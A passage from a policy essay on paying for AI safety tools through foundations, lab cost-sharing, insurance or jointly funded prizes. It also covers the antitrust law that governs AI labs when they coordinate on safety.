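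A foundation can pay for work that a government would be slow to approve, but it has a smaller budget and no power to demand access. Some of its money may come from lab founders, as Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Donors who helped run a lab may know what safety work costs, which would reduce the hidden-cost problem. They may also favour that lab's methods, so an independent body should run the tests.

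The labs could also share the cost. Suppose a detector costs 60 and is worth 25 to each of three labs. None would build it alone, but all three would gain by paying 20 each. The labs know more about costs than an outside funder does, and no one has to raise taxes. But each lab has an incentive to understate the detector's value and leave the others to pay, so hidden value is again an obstacle.

Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance deals with this by making labs contribute through their premiums. If the labs jointly owned the insurer, it would resemble a shared research company, and no lab could use its results without paying. Trout concedes that the insurer wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products it covers.

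#### Whether competitors may cooperate

Labs that pool money for safety tools have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which US officials said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Sharing warnings about model weaknesses and methods for fixing them fits that precedent fairly well. Agreements on when to release a model or how fast to develop one are much riskier.

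The labs disagree about whether they need new antitrust protection. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October companies had asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown.

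Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that large companies want both permission to work together and rules that keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, has made a similar complaint. Their concern applies to safety tools, because a group of large labs could set a safety standard that only its members' tools meet.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, found little support for an exemption from antitrust law and more for official guidance. One expert warned that the Supreme Court may already have ruled out weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition between labs makes them neglect dangers, and proposes legislation and guidance to let them coordinate.

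A jointly funded prize is easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it adds a product and leaves each lab free to decide what to release and when. Making the tool free also helps, since the group can't then use it to exclude a competitor. The labs would still have to be careful about the terms. If they agreed to cap what they pay outside developers for safety tools, they would be acting as a cartel of buyers. And if they promised not to launch new models until somebody won, the prize would become an agreement about release dates.

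Existing law gives joint research some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a qualifying venture's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it outright, but Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial. The Justice Department can also review a proposed arrangement and say whether it would object. A favourable answer doesn't stop state governments or private companies from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find official guidance persuasive.
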